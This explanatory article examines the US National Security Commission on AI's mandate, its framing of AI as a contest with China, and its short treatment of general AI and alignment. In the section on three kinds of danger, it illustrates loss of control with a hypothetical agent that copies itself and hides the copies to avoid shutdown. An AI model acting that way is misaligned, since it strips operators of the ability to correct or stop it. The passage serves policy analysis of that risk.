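# The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and the risks of general AI

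## What was the commission, and what was it asked to do?

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was a temporary federal commission that advised the US Congress and the President on artificial intelligence (AI). Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. Its 15 members first met in March 2019, published their final report in March 2021 and disbanded on 1 October 2021. The report is a plan for keeping the United States ahead of China in AI. None of its 16 chapters focuses mainly on AI systems that could match or exceed people at most intellectual work, or on what might happen if people could not control them. The instructions Congress gave the commission may help explain why.

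### How Congress created it

The commission began with Elise Stefanik, a Republican representative from New York who chaired a House subcommittee on emerging threats. The American Institute of Physics called her "the key lawmaker" behind the provision that created it. Her first bill provided for 11 members and up to $10 million of Pentagon money, according to Inside Defense's *Stefanik aims to establish military-focused AI commission*. In May 2018 Senators Joni Ernst and Catherine Cortez Masto proposed a larger commission of 15 in the *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018*. The secretary of commerce would choose one member, the secretary of defense two, and the leading majority and minority members of six congressional committees the other 12.

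Congress created the 15-member commission in Section 1051 of the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019, the annual law on military programs and spending. Members of Congress were to appoint 12 commissioners, and the secretaries of defense and commerce the other three. President Trump signed the act on 13 August 2018. In *Statement on Signing the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, Trump (2018) argued that a body with so many legislative appointees could not sit in the executive branch, where Section 1051 had placed it, and said his administration would treat it as an independent entity.

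Each member was one politician's choice. Representative Frank Pallone, for instance, picked Mignon Clyburn, a former member of the Federal Communications Commission (Multichannel News, *Mignon Clyburn Named to Artificial Intelligence Commission*). The full list came out on 18 January 2019. C4ISRNET's *Is $10 million and 22 months enough to shape the future of artificial intelligence?* (2019) described the members as mostly people who already built or bought AI.

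### The mandate

Congress told the commission to "consider the methods and means necessary to advance the development" of AI, machine learning and associated technologies to meet US national security and defense needs. Congress therefore assumed that the country should advance AI, and did not ask the commission whether some kinds of AI should not be built.

Congress then listed ten subjects for review, which appear in slides that NSCAI (2020) released in response to a records request. Five concern national strength: American competitiveness in AI, ways to keep a technological advantage, international cooperation and foreign investment, support for research, and the recruitment and training of talent. Another covers data standards and the sharing of training data, and another the ethics of AI in defense. An eighth covers the risks of military uses of AI by the United States and other countries,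 including questions about the law of armed conflict and "escalation dynamics". The last two are open-ended, asking the commission to consider "the evolution of AI and appropriate mechanisms for managing such technology" in national security and defense, and any other matter it judged relevant to the common defense.

The list does not include general AI or loss of control, but members who wanted to study either could have relied on the clauses about the evolution of AI and other relevant matters. The mandate directed the commission toward competition but did not limit it to that subject. Congress was more explicit about general AI in January 2021, when it created a civilian advisory body under the provision that is now the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, that committee must advise on the state of the science, including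 work toward artificial general intelligence.

The enacted mandate is also narrower than the one in the Senate bill. Ernst and Cortez Masto had wanted the commission to examine displaced workers, privacy, and the risk that terrorists or other non-state actors might acquire military AI. Their bill also guaranteed dissenting members space in an appendix to each report. The law that the U.S. Congress enacted requires the reports to be public, with a classified annex where necessary, but neither guarantees nor forbids dissents. Schmidt and Work steered the commission toward agreement. Work told reporters that he wanted every recommendation to rest on consensus, "preferably unanimous", according to C4ISRNET's *National security commission will offer big AI report in 2021* (2019). His reason was conflicts of interest, since requiring consensus would prevent any single member from tilting the result.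 It also makes it harder for one worried member to get a speculative danger into the text.

Yll Bajraktari, who ran the staff, understood the mandate in terms of competition. In *Letter from the Executive Director*, he wrote that Congress had given the commission a mission "to maintain the United States' advantage in artificial intelligence", which is close to the second of the ten items.

### What counted as AI

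Congress supplied its own definition of AI, in five parts. The commission reprinted it in a footnote to NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, an introductory chapter of the final report. In slightly shortened form, AI includes:

1. a system that performs tasks in varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight, or that learns from experience and improves with data;
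2. a system, in software, hardware or another form, that solves tasks requiring human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication or physical action;
3. a system "designed to think or act like a human", with neural networks and cognitive architectures (software modeled on the structure of the mind) as examples;
4. a group of methods for approximating some cognitive task, machine learning among them;
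5. a system designed to act rationally, such as a software agent or robot that achieves its goals by perceiving, planning, reasoning, learning, communicating, deciding and acting.

Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act* shows that the same five parts appear in Section 238(g) of the act, so Congress did not tailor them to the commission. They are very broad. A spam filter falls under the fourth part. A machine that could do any intellectual work a person can would fall under the third, and very probably under the second and fifth as well. The law therefore did not exclude general AI. The members paraphrased the definition in the body of their chapter as covering human-like tasks and technologies that may learn and act autonomously, and left the words about thinking or acting like a human in the footnote.

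Three terms classify AI by capability. *Narrow AI* performs one task or a small family of tasks, such as recognizing faces or playing chess. *General AI*, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), could match people across most intellectual tasks. *Superintelligence* would far exceed people across most of those tasks. A narrow system can be superhuman at its task, as chess programs have been for decades, without being any closer to superintelligence.

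NSCAI's *Interim Report* (2019) described AGI as the goal of building systems that can perform all the same intellectual tasks as humans. It cited *Superintelligence* on the gap between machines and people, the 2014 book in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined how such machines might arise and escape human control. The report also noted that researchers disagreed widely about when AGI might come. Eight months into their work, the members chose to set AGI aside "in the near term" and deal with narrow systems.

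### What AI could do at the time

The choice looked reasonable to many people in 2019. The best-known success of the preceding years was AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one in March 2016. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else. The AI that most people used in daily life was also narrow, doing tasks such as ranking search results, planning routes and suggesting films.

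In 2020, midway through the commission's work, OpenAI presented GPT-3, a language model trained to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Users found that it could write articles, translate, answer questions and produce simple computer code, often after seeing only a few examples in the prompt. It also made things up and became incoherent in long passages. NSCAI's final report cited the GPT-3 paper and observed that few people would have predicted such fluent text five years earlier. The members still described the statistical machine learning of the day as opaque, prone to absorb bias from its training data, dependent on many labeled examples and unable to generalize from one narrow task to related ones. The last two points describe GPT-3 poorly, because it learned from text that nobody had labeled for the purpose and a single model handled many tasks without retraining. GPT-3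 was far from general AI, but it was already less narrow than the systems the commission had in mind in 2019.

### Three kinds of danger

Discussions of AI risk often run together three things that call for different remedies.

An *accident* is harm from a system that fails or behaves in a way its makers and users did not intend. Suppose engineers train a target-recognition program on clear images of desert terrain, and an army uses it in a foggy town, where it labels a bus as a missile launcher. The program has no aim of its own to defend, and the operators can switch it off once they notice the error. Testing the program better and limiting where the army may use it would address most of the problem.

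*Inadvertent escalation* occurs when a conflict grows more violent without any government choosing it. Two navies might each put an automated defense system on their ships. One system jams a drone that has come too close, the other treats the jamming as the start of an attack and fires, and the first fires back, all before an officer on either side has understood the situation. Each system may have worked as designed. Testing one alone would not reveal the danger, which lies in how the two react to each other. Remedies include agreements between governments and rules that keep a person involved in the decision.

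*Loss of control* means that an AI system pursues aims its operators do not want, and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. For example, a capable software agent told to keep a computer network running might work out that a shutdown would prevent this, copy itself to outside machines and hide the copies from the staff. The staff could then no longer rely on the off switch to stop it. People who worry about general AI and superintelligence usually have this danger in mind, since a more capable system would be better at getting around its operators.

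In its November 2019 *Interim Report*, NSCAI warned that countries might field AI before it was ready, that such systems are brittle in unfamiliar conditions, and that interactions between several of them could produce catastrophic results. The supporting endnote cites a 2018 paper by former Navy secretary Richard Danzig that has "loss of control" in its subtitle. Danzig used the phrase for militaries losing control over the effects of technologies they are racing to adopt, including accidents and escalation. The citation is therefore not evidence that the commission's members were discussing a system that resists its operators.

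### From first meeting to final report

Congress asked for an initial report by 9 February 2019 and a final one in October 2020. The commission missed the first deadline because it did not meet until 11 March 2019, in Arlington, Virginia. The next defense authorization act extended its work to March 2021. C4ISRNET pointed out that the final report would therefore reach a newly elected Congress instead of arriving around the November 2020 election.

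The members published in stages, because they expected the technology to move while they worked.

| Date | Document | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Initial report | Four pages on organization and plans |
| November 2019 | Interim report | First assessment, seven principles, five lines of effort |
| March 2020 | First quarterly memorandum | Recommendations with draft legislation |
| July 2020 | Second quarterly memorandum | Further recommendations |
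| October 2020 | Second interim report, combined with third-quarter recommendations | Research, military uses, talent, technology protection, cooperation and ethics |
| January 2021 | Draft of the final report | Text for public discussion |
| March 2021 | Final report | 16 chapters and detailed plans for action |

*U.S. AI Commission Releases Initial Report, Priorities Ignored, Secret Meetings Continue* (2019), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), immediately criticized the initial report for not mentioning the risks of AI or escalation dynamics, although Congress had expressly asked about them. EPIC is a civil-liberties group that later sued the commission for its records. The omission alone proves little, since the report contained no findings on any subject; Work said there was "not a lot of substance" in it.

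A draft of the commission's first report (NSCAI, 2019) described four working groups, on leadership in research, national security applications, the workforce, and international competitiveness and cooperation. It also described three special projects, on public-private partnerships, ethics and data. Most of the ten subjects in the mandate had their own group or project, but the risks of military use and the future evolution of AI did not. Accidents, escalation and general AI would most naturally have come up under those two subjects.

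The later papers kept this competitive purpose. In a letter at the front of NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020), the commissioners wrote that they were determined to "accelerate U.S. efforts to win the AI competition". In a more tentative passage of the second memorandum, NSCAI (2020) described members trying to imagine a future altered by technologies that in some cases had not yet arrived, and "to separate hype from reality". By October 2020 the recommendations filled a volume of well over 200 pages, NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations*.

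The January 2021 draft differs from the March 2021 final report, so a sentence in the draft doesn't prove what the commission finally endorsed. According to the preface to NSCAI's *Final Report*, all the members reached consensus on the final version, which they presented as "a strategy for winning the AI era". NSCAI's online table of contents, *The Final Report*, lists two parts of eight chapters each. The first, "Defending America in the AI Era", covers threats, military and intelligence uses, autonomous weapons, the reliability of AI systems and civil liberties. The second, "Winning the Technology Competition", covers talent, research funding, patents, microchips, the protection of technology and work with allies.

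## How did the final report make AI a contest with China?

In the executive summary of its final report, the commission called the growing ability of computers to do work that otherwise needs human intelligence "world altering", and warned that China could overtake the United States as the leader in AI within a decade if trends did not change. A government that believes AI will alter the world need not treat it as a contest, and could turn to regulation, shared research or international limits. The commission concluded that the United States had to spend far more on AI and put it to use sooner.

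### From a powerful technology to a national contest

The argument begins with how widely AI applies. The members wrote that a machine that perceives, evaluates and acts faster and more accurately than a person is an advantage in any field, civilian or military. They applied to AI Thomas Edison's description of electricity as "a field of fields". NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021), the January text for public discussion, lists healthcare, food production and environmental sustainability among the parts of national power that AI would advance. On this view, a country that falls behind in AI will in time fall behind in most other things, so a lead in computer science becomes a matter of national security. The members thought leadership in AI would not be enough, and wanted the country to lead in seven other technologies too, including biotechnology, quantum computing and energy storage.

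Few countries could compete on that scale. The draft names only the United States and China as having the resources, companies, talent and research base to lead the world. The final report's chapter on strategy, summarized online in NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, calls the two countries "the world's two AI leaders". It acknowledges that most indexes still put the United States ahead, but gives China a "reasonable chance" of overtaking it in the coming decade. The draft's introduction cites thin evidence for its claims about China's position. For the claim that China was already an equal in some areas, it cites an August 2020 article by Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, and Schmidt, the commission's own chair. For the forecast that China could take the lead, it cites a ranking by Tortoise Media, a news company.

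The draft also describes China's national plan for AI, which the State Council, the country's cabinet, issued in July 2017 with goals and timelines for leading the world by 2030. The draft names six "national champion" companies, among them Huawei, Baidu and Tencent, which the government supported to develop AI at home, serve military and security programs and win markets abroad. NSCAI's *Technology Protection*, a summary of another chapter, puts the cost to the United States of Chinese technology theft at $300 billion to $600 billion a year. That figure comes from a newspaper report quoting the head of a US counterintelligence center, and it covers all technology, not just AI.

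The members also thought that the country in second place might never catch up. In the draft they described a loop in which a company with more users collects more data, more data produce better algorithms, and better results attract more users. Eventually a few companies dominate the market and newcomers cannot catch up. The final report's executive summary says more briefly that advances in AI "build on themselves and confer significant first-mover advantages".

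The loop describes search engines, online shops and social media better than it describes military AI, because those businesses learn from their customers. More users on a shopping app don't help a navy recognize the sound of enemy submarines. The members also believed that AI was often open-source and spreading quickly, which ought to help those who start late. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work tried to reconcile this with the loop. They accepted that the tools were spreading, but observed that the most advanced work needed ever more computing power and data, and worried that only a few big companies and powerful states could afford it.

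The argument about these companies also involves political values. In the draft, the members reasoned that if Chinese firms ran other countries' networks, shops and social media, Beijing could collect foreign users' data, spread propaganda and put pressure on governments. The final text supports this reasoning. In NSCAI's *A Favorable International Technology Order*, the members warned of China's growing leverage over countries that depend on its technology, and noted that Chinese firms had sold surveillance and "smart city" systems to hundreds of cities. However, the sale of a camera network does not force a government to abuse it. The members partly conceded this in the draft, where they wrote that technology has no ideology of its own and that more than half of the world's advanced democracies already used AI for surveillance.

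The commission based its case for government action on these claims about China. The members argued in the draft that American companies compete for market share and do not serve as instruments of the state, and that even the largest could not be expected to match China's resources. The US government therefore had to spend, organize and adopt AI itself. "We should embrace the AI competition," Schmidt and Work wrote. They said countries should "race together" toward goals such as new vaccines, but the United States had to win the part of the competition that was sharpening its rivalry with China.

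### The price of winning

The members attached numbers and dates to their main demands.

| Demand | Amount or deadline |
|---|---|
| Make the Defense Department and intelligence agencies "AI-ready" | By 2025 |
| Expand federal AI research and open it to more people | $40 billion |
| Double non-defense AI research funding every year | $32 billion a year by fiscal 2026 |
| Rebuild chip manufacturing in the United States | About $35 billion |
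| Stay ahead of China in advanced chips | At least two generations |
| Raise federal research spending in all fields | At least 1% of GDP |
| Set up a private fund for AI research and education | $1 billion over five years |

To be "AI-ready", the Pentagon would need shared digital infrastructure, staff who understood the technology, faster purchasing and new ideas about how to fight. It would also have to give up weapons and equipment unsuited to AI-enabled warfare.

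The research budget would have grown very fast. According to NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation*, the government spent just under $1 billion on non-defense AI research in fiscal 2020, and the Trump administration proposed $1.5 billion for 2021. An increase to $32 billion would have brought AI funding close to that of biomedical research, for which the National Institutes of Health had $41 billion in 2020. Schmidt and Work called their $40 billion a "modest down payment" and expected hundreds of billions in federal spending to follow. They compared it to the Interstate Highway System, which President Eisenhower and Congress began with $10 billion in 1956, or $96 billion in 2021 dollars.

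Congress never came near the target. *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, puts federal spending on non-defense AI research at roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025, about a fifth of the $16 billion in the commission's schedule for that year. Private investment in American AI passed $109 billion in 2024. This weighs against the draft's claim that large technology firms could not be expected to make the investments the country needed to stay ahead, although companies do not always fund the kinds of research a government would choose.

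The commission called for chip subsidies because of where the most advanced chips were made. Schmidt and Work pointed out that a single plant, 110 miles across the water from China, made the vast majority of them. A recent shortage had cost one American carmaker an estimated $2.5 billion, and a deliberate blockade would cost far more. The commission also wanted to hold China back. It wanted the Netherlands and Japan to join the United States in refusing, as a rule, to license exports to China of the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto chips. It wrote that export controls should also "slow competitors' efforts to develop indigenous industries" in sensitive technologies with defense uses.

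The members proposed a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House to direct all this, chaired by the vice president and run day to day by a new presidential assistant. Separate councils already dealt with security, the economy and science, and in the members' view only the president or vice president could settle disputes among them. NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021), the detailed plan that accompanied the chapter, includes a draft executive order. The order would have required an annual National Technology Strategy with nine elements, including the state of American leadership, the strength of rivals, talent, research priorities and export controls. None of the nine would have required the council to examine whether a technology might be dangerous in itself.

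Supporters liked how specific the plan was. *A Solid Plan to Compete with China in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which the Center for a New American Security published the day the report came out, welcomed the plan as the start of a national strategy for technology in general.

### Haste and delay

The members took their rule for balancing speed against risk in the contest from the basketball coach John Wooden, who advised people to "be quick, but don't hurry". They quoted him in the January draft, where they also gave reasons for care: some AI systems were "narrow and brittle", all needed rigorous testing, and badly designed autonomous weapons could increase the risk of military escalation.

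But their warning about hurrying is mostly about trust. Haste would be "counterproductive and dangerous", they wrote, if it caused Americans to lose confidence in the benefits of AI. The executive summary of the final report makes a similar argument: AI systems that often fail will lose the support of officials, operators, Congress and the public. A failed system is treated here mainly as an obstacle to using more AI, with less attention to the soldier or bystander it might hurt.

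The members described the danger of delay in much stronger terms. They called facing an enemy that had AI without using it themselves "an invitation to disaster", and said American forces could lose their technical advantage within ten years. They reasoned in the draft that AI would cut the time for some military decisions from minutes to seconds, and that no human operator could keep track of a swarm of drones or a volley of missiles without help from machines. Delay would also "push all of the risk onto the next generation", which might have to fight a modern enemy with old equipment.

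The commission therefore saw delay as the greater risk. The argument from speed is plausible for missile defense, where navies already rely on automation because people react too slowly. It is weaker for many other uses of AI that the members wanted to speed up, such as logistics, office work and intelligence analysis, where a few months of extra testing would rarely decide a battle. The claim about the next generation is also too strong, because an army that fields an unreliable system immediately puts some of the risk on its own soldiers and nearby civilians.

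### How much of the report concerns China?

Inside Defense reported that the commission approached most of its findings and recommendations "through the lens of competition with China". But MacroPolo (2021), a research group that studied China's economy, found that the core recommendations dealt with domestic policy and had "only tangential ties to US policy toward China". For example, the commission wanted to give a green card to everyone who earned a doctorate in science or engineering in the United States, and to double the number of green cards for skilled workers.

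The two readings are compatible. The report cites China as the reason to act, but most of its proposals concern American laboratories, schools, visa offices and chip factories. Many of them could be defended without mentioning China, since a country might want more scientists or a second source of chips anyway. The commission's members evidently thought that rivalry with China would persuade Congress to fund the proposals.

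The report also covers dangers other than China. Schmidt and Work expected criminals and terrorists to use AI for cyberattacks and to turn commercial drones into "smart weapons". The members accused Russia of spreading disinformation and stealing technology, though on a smaller scale than China, and in the draft they criticized it for testing autonomous systems on the battlefield in Syria. They also cited Azerbaijan's use of Turkish drones and Israeli loitering munitions (weapons that circle until they find a target) against Armenia in 2020 as proof that autonomous weapons had already spread beyond the great powers.

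The final report has a chapter on civil liberties. The members asked for agencies to be more open about how they use AI, for tools to audit that use, and for ways for people to challenge decisions that affect them. They also wanted a task force on privacy and civil rights. These proposals would restrain the American government and do nothing directly to slow China, but the members tied them to the contest because they wanted the United States to offer the world a democratic model of AI in place of the Chinese one.

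The commission recommended "targeted disentanglement" from China, by which it meant cutting links in a few sensitive sectors and leaving the rest. It described the ties between American and Chinese researchers and companies as "often mutually beneficial". One reason for keeping most links was talent, since 85% to 90% of the Chinese students who earned doctorates at American universities stayed in the United States. Jodi Xu Klein's coverage in the South China Morning Post gave equal weight to the commission's call for head-on competition and its advice against full decoupling.

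The members also proposed a regular dialogue with China on science and technology, led by the State Department. The two governments would look for joint projects on climate change, public health, food safety and natural disasters, and discuss their disputes over issues such as data, patents and technical standards. Talks on military AI would take place separately. The suggested topics do not include the safety of advanced civilian AI, although the list was only illustrative.

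### Does talk of a race create one?

The members had framed their task as a contest well before 2021. The first of the seven principles in their November 2019 interim report made global leadership in AI a national security priority, and the second treated the adoption of AI for defense as urgent. The commission also used slides on Chinese technology in 2019 that made similar comparisons between the two countries. The qualifications date from the same year, as another of the seven principles was that protecting America's lead should not sacrifice free inquiry, free enterprise or the free flow of ideas.

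In a 2018 paper published months before Congress created the commission, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge warned that AI race rhetoric itself could encourage developers to neglect safety and make conflict more likely. Their reasoning resembles the security dilemma in international relations. A government that announces it must win in AI, doubles its budget and restricts chip sales to its rival may intend only to protect itself. The rival's officials cannot be sure of that, so they raise their own budget and build their own chip industry, which the first government takes as proof that it was right to worry. Both governments then have less time for testing and less reason to agree to limits, though neither wanted that result.

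The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* criticized the commission itself on similar grounds. It drew a parallel with the Cold War, when the Soviet Union saw ballistic missiles as a way to overpower the United States. The commission described China as seeing AI in much the same way.

The commission's own writing contains some evidence of such a spiral. It wrote in the draft that AlphaGo's victory had "shocked other nations into action", and China published its national plan 16 months after the match. If one company's success at a board game could help prompt a national program, an openly declared American campaign to win the AI era would probably have some effect too.

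Later research on scientific ties is also consistent with the criticism. The Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors restraint in foreign policy, found that American and Chinese science had gradually but incompletely separated over the past decade. It attributed this to rising political tension, American fears of theft and espionage, and China's determination to rely less on foreign partners. These causes probably strengthen one another, since a country that expects to lose access to foreign technology has good reason to make its own. The institute also described harms to the United States, including damage to its universities and to the openness of its research. But the separation began before the commission existed, and the trend alone can't show how much the commission's report added to it.

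The commission would probably reply that China's plans were real and public. Beijing issued its AI plan in July 2017, a year before Congress created the commission, so the commission's language cannot have caused it. Recent scholarship also describes a state that tries to direct science toward national goals. *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development* (Cheung, 2025) starts from the premise that the United States and China are "locked in a grand struggle" for dominance among the great powers. The Hoover Institution (2025) described how the Chinese Communist Party set up a Central Science and Technology Commission in 2023 to take unified charge of research. It also quoted a June 2025 report that compares state-organized science to an elite military force fighting "hard battles", which suggests that Americans are not alone in speaking of science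 as a contest.

This evidence does not refute the critics, because the dates fit both accounts. The 2017 plan shows that China had its own ambitions before the US commission began writing. The party created its new commission two years after the final report, and after the United States had tightened its controls on chips, so it could have been continuing its old ambitions, responding to American pressure, or both. Cheung's premise cannot settle the matter either, because it is the point in dispute.

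The two sides disagree most about what China would have done if the United States had chosen restraint. China's published goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 shows that it wanted to be ahead, but not whether it would have turned down an agreement that slowed both countries, or whether it was trying to build general AI at all. A defender of the commission could point out that China had resisted American attempts to open a strategic security dialogue for nearly a decade, as the members noted. But those attempts concerned strategic security in general, and despite the refusals, the members wrote that the dialogue was needed more than ever.

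## What did the final report say about general AI?

The commission's main discussion of general AI is one paragraph, "Toward More General Artificial Intelligence", in the introductory chapter on what AI is. In the January 2021 draft, the members wrote that breakthroughs were decades away but urged the United States to work toward them anyway, and they did not mention any dangers. They revised the paragraph before March, and on page 36 of the final report they briefly acknowledged that more general AI could bring new risks. They also called for work to keep AI systems aligned with human goals and values, but did not include a plan for it.

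### The January paragraph

The paragraph comes last in a list of research frontiers, after teamwork between people and AI, new ways of learning, edge computing (running AI on a phone or sensor instead of a distant server) and reasoning. NSCAI kept its heading and opening sentence word for word in the final report. The other quotations below from the paragraph come from NSCAI's January draft, so they show what the members were prepared to publish then, not what they endorsed in March.

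The members began by saying that AI had so far shown "narrow and deep competencies" but lacked three abilities that people have. People learn without anyone having to supply the right answer to every example. They carry skills from one task to another, as a car driver does when first driving a van. They also build up and reason with large amounts of common sense.

The members then introduced the term "artificial general intelligence", which they said some researchers used for the goal of extending AI "beyond narrow, vertical wedges of expertise". In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell similarly traced the term's popularity to researchers in the late 1990s and early 2000s who thought their field had become too absorbed in single tasks such as chess. The draft's definition is much looser than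 the one in the commission's 2019 interim report, which required a system to perform all the same intellectual tasks as a person. A program that could write passable essays, translate and produce computer code would go beyond one wedge of expertise but fall far short of the 2019 definition.

The members then reported a debate without taking a side. Some researchers expected specific breakthroughs to produce more general, human-like abilities. Others expected AI's abilities to keep widening, one kind of skill at a time. The difference matters to governments because if general AI depends on a sudden discovery, officials may get little warning and need plans ready in advance. If it comes gradually, they can measure progress and decide beforehand what to do when systems reach a given level.

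The members wrote only that either route would require "significant progress across the research areas mentioned in this section". This condition is strange because one of those areas is edge computing. Smaller, more efficient chips would help put AI into a drone or a phone, but a general system could run in a data center.

The members wrote a single sentence about who was trying to build general AI: "There are some efforts to pursue more general AI." Its footnote cites two popular web articles, "Top 4 AI companies leading in the race towards Artificial General Intelligence" and "9 Companies Doing Exceptional Work In AGI, Just Like OpenAI". The members cited research conference papers for much narrower points in the same pages, such as how people and machines can divide up work.

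Better evidence was available. Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence* reports that a 2020 survey identified 72 active AGI research projects in 37 countries. The survey came out at the very end of that year, so the commission's members had little time to use it, but the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which produced it, had published an earlier edition in 2017. The commission wanted to know whether China was overtaking the United States in AI, so it had an obvious reason to ask which countries were working on the most powerful form of it.

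In the next sentence, the members wrote that more general AI "would have an enormous impact economically, socially, and in terms of security". They did not say whether the impact on security would be good or bad, or for whom. The sentence is consistent with an American lead, a Chinese lead or a system that nobody could control.

The commission's members ended by predicting that breakthroughs were "decades away and in no way guaranteed" and recommending that the country not shy away from "studying, analyzing, and working to achieve" more human-like systems. Studying and analyzing could include research into dangers, but "working to achieve" means trying to build such systems, and the members set no condition that had to be met first.

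The text that follows is entirely optimistic. The members described a future in which AI "empowers humanity in unprecedented ways", with better translation, faster disaster relief and advances in science, medicine and farming. Just before the paragraph on general AI, they predicted that research on common-sense reasoning would make AI easier to explain and bias easier to find, and thought this would be essential to making more general systems trustworthy.

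The members described a system with common sense as one that could model "the physical properties, purpose, intentions, and behavior of people and objects" and work out the likely results of an action. This would make a household robot or a planning tool more useful, but it would also help a system with unwanted aims predict when its operators were about to switch it off. The members' optimistic account leaves out this difficulty, which is a central part of the worry about loss of control.

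### What changed by March

The members' revision dealt with some of this. The final text mentions new concerns and risks from advances in AI, including more general abilities, and the need for policies and technical advances to keep systems aligned with human goals and values. Researchers use the term *value alignment* for designing a system so that what it tries to do matches what people want from it, which addresses loss of control more directly than ordinary testing does. The software agent in the earlier example, which copies itself to avoid a shutdown, may pass every test of whether it can keep a network running, but the problem is what it will do to keep the network running.

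The members mentioned safety in connection with general AI and wrote that the United States should monitor advances in AI and invest as necessary. But they did not describe how an advanced system might cause harm, or name loss of control as a risk. They also did not assign the monitoring to an agency or list developments that should prompt a response.

The report's structure made the passage on page 36 easy to overlook. NSCAI's *Appendices and Blueprints* organizes the detailed action plans by the report's 16 numbered chapters, and the passage is in the introductory chapter, which is not one of them. An official who agreed with the passage would have had to decide alone which agency should act, what it should measure and how much to spend. For the Technology Competitiveness Council, by contrast, the commission's members drafted an executive order and listed what the council's annual strategy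 had to contain.

The commission's earlier reports gave the final report little to build on about AGI, because the members had set the subject aside in November 2019. In the combined interim and third-quarter report of October 2020, Schmidt and Work wrote that an AI revolution "playing out before our eyes" had disrupted the strategic landscape. They were describing a competition between states, already under way, in which narrow systems were enough to cause alarm.

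The commission also heard from organizations that work on the dangers of advanced AI. In October 2020 the Future of Life Institute (2020) sent it a joint comment with the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. They praised the commission's papers on AI and the COVID-19 pandemic, and urged it to include pandemics and other "non-traditional" security concerns in its main work. The comment shows that the members were in contact with people who could have advised them on loss of control, but it does not show whether this contact led to the change on page 36.

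In NSCAI's *Chair and Vice Chair Letter*, Schmidt and Work supplied an argument for doing more. They quoted former secretary of state Henry Kissinger's observation that leaders have the most freedom to act when they know least, and have often lost that freedom by the time they know more. They used it to justify making large decisions about AI before anyone fully understood the technology. The same reasoning applies to general AI, because a government can most easily set conditions on a technology before companies have built it and come to depend on it.

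In 2021 nobody knew which rules would make a general system safe, and a rule written for the wrong kind of machine might have been useless or harmful. Basic research is a sensible choice under that much uncertainty, and the final report called for technical work on alignment. But that uncertainty doesn't explain why the commission's members gave nobody the job of monitoring. An annual report on what the most capable systems could do would have cost little and required no theory of how general AI would work.

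Later security discussions suggest what such monitoring might involve. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) summarizes a forum held with the Future of Life Institute in the US Capitol in September 2025. Participants discussed which warning signs might show that AI was becoming more general and autonomous, and how policymakers should understand the new capabilities. Although they had four more years of evidence than the commission, their questions would have made sense in 2021.

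### How people read the report in 2021

Most of the early attention went to other parts of the report. On the day of publication, VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report* opened with China's challenge to American technological dominance and the commission's spending plans, and CNAS welcomed a plan for competing with China. Both fairly reflected where the commission had put its effort. A journalist with a few hours to describe 16 chapters and dozens of recommendations had little reason to dwell on a paragraph about general AI in the introduction.

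At least one AI safety commentator welcomed page 36 of the report as an acknowledgment that AGI could be dangerous and one of the first calls for value alignment from a leading government. The praise is understandable, since official documents rarely mentioned the subject then. But it is also generous, because the commission's members wrote about risks in general terms and did not say that a machine might resist correction.

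The January draft gives a different impression from the final report. The draft's best-known phrase, "decades away", cannot be treated as the commission's settled forecast just because it appeared in a text for public discussion.

### Was "decades away" a reasonable forecast?

Two pages before the forecast, the members warned that "forecasting the future of AI is difficult", citing the unexpected progress of language models such as GPT-3. They then made a confident forecast about a much harder question. They had been more cautious in 2019, when they stressed how widely researchers disagreed. The draft does not explain why they had become more certain, and GPT-3, which had appeared in the meantime, was a reason to be less certain.

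With this forecast, the members also in effect took a side in a debate they had left open a few sentences earlier. "Breakthroughs" can be decades away only if general AI requires them. On the gradual view, researchers might get there by improving and combining existing methods, without any single discovery.

The phrase was, however, a fair summary of what many experts believed. McKinsey's *An executive primer on artificial general intelligence* reported that many of the most respected researchers thought AGI was decades away, and that some did not expect it this century. In the largest survey of the period, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers in 2016 when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers of 352 respondents gave a 50% chance of this within 45 years, or by about 2061.

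The same survey gave a 10% chance within nine years, or by about 2025. Machines that can do everything did not arrive by then, but the phrase "decades away" left out the chance that they would. In 2016 the head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy similarly put the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years at 10% or more, in an essay now published as Coefficient Giving's *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*. He meant AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Someone can accept that estimate and still think such AI is most likely decades away.

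The smaller chance may matter more to a security commission, because governments prepare even for events they do not expect if being unprepared would be too damaging. The commission reasoned this way about microchips. It did not have to show that a blockade of Taiwan was likely before asking for subsidies to rebuild chip manufacturing at home. If there was a one-in-ten chance of general AI within 20 years, and the impact on security would be "enormous", the same reasoning would have justified at least a modest plan.

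Stanford University's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (AI100) asks a panel of scholars to assess the field every few years. In September 2021, the panel addressed a question close to the commission's in *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?* The panel judged that current methods were "still far from producing fully general AI systems", which broadly agrees with the draft. But it gave no date, and it explained in more detail which obstacles were shrinking.

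| Human ability in the January draft | State of research according to AI100 |
|---|---|
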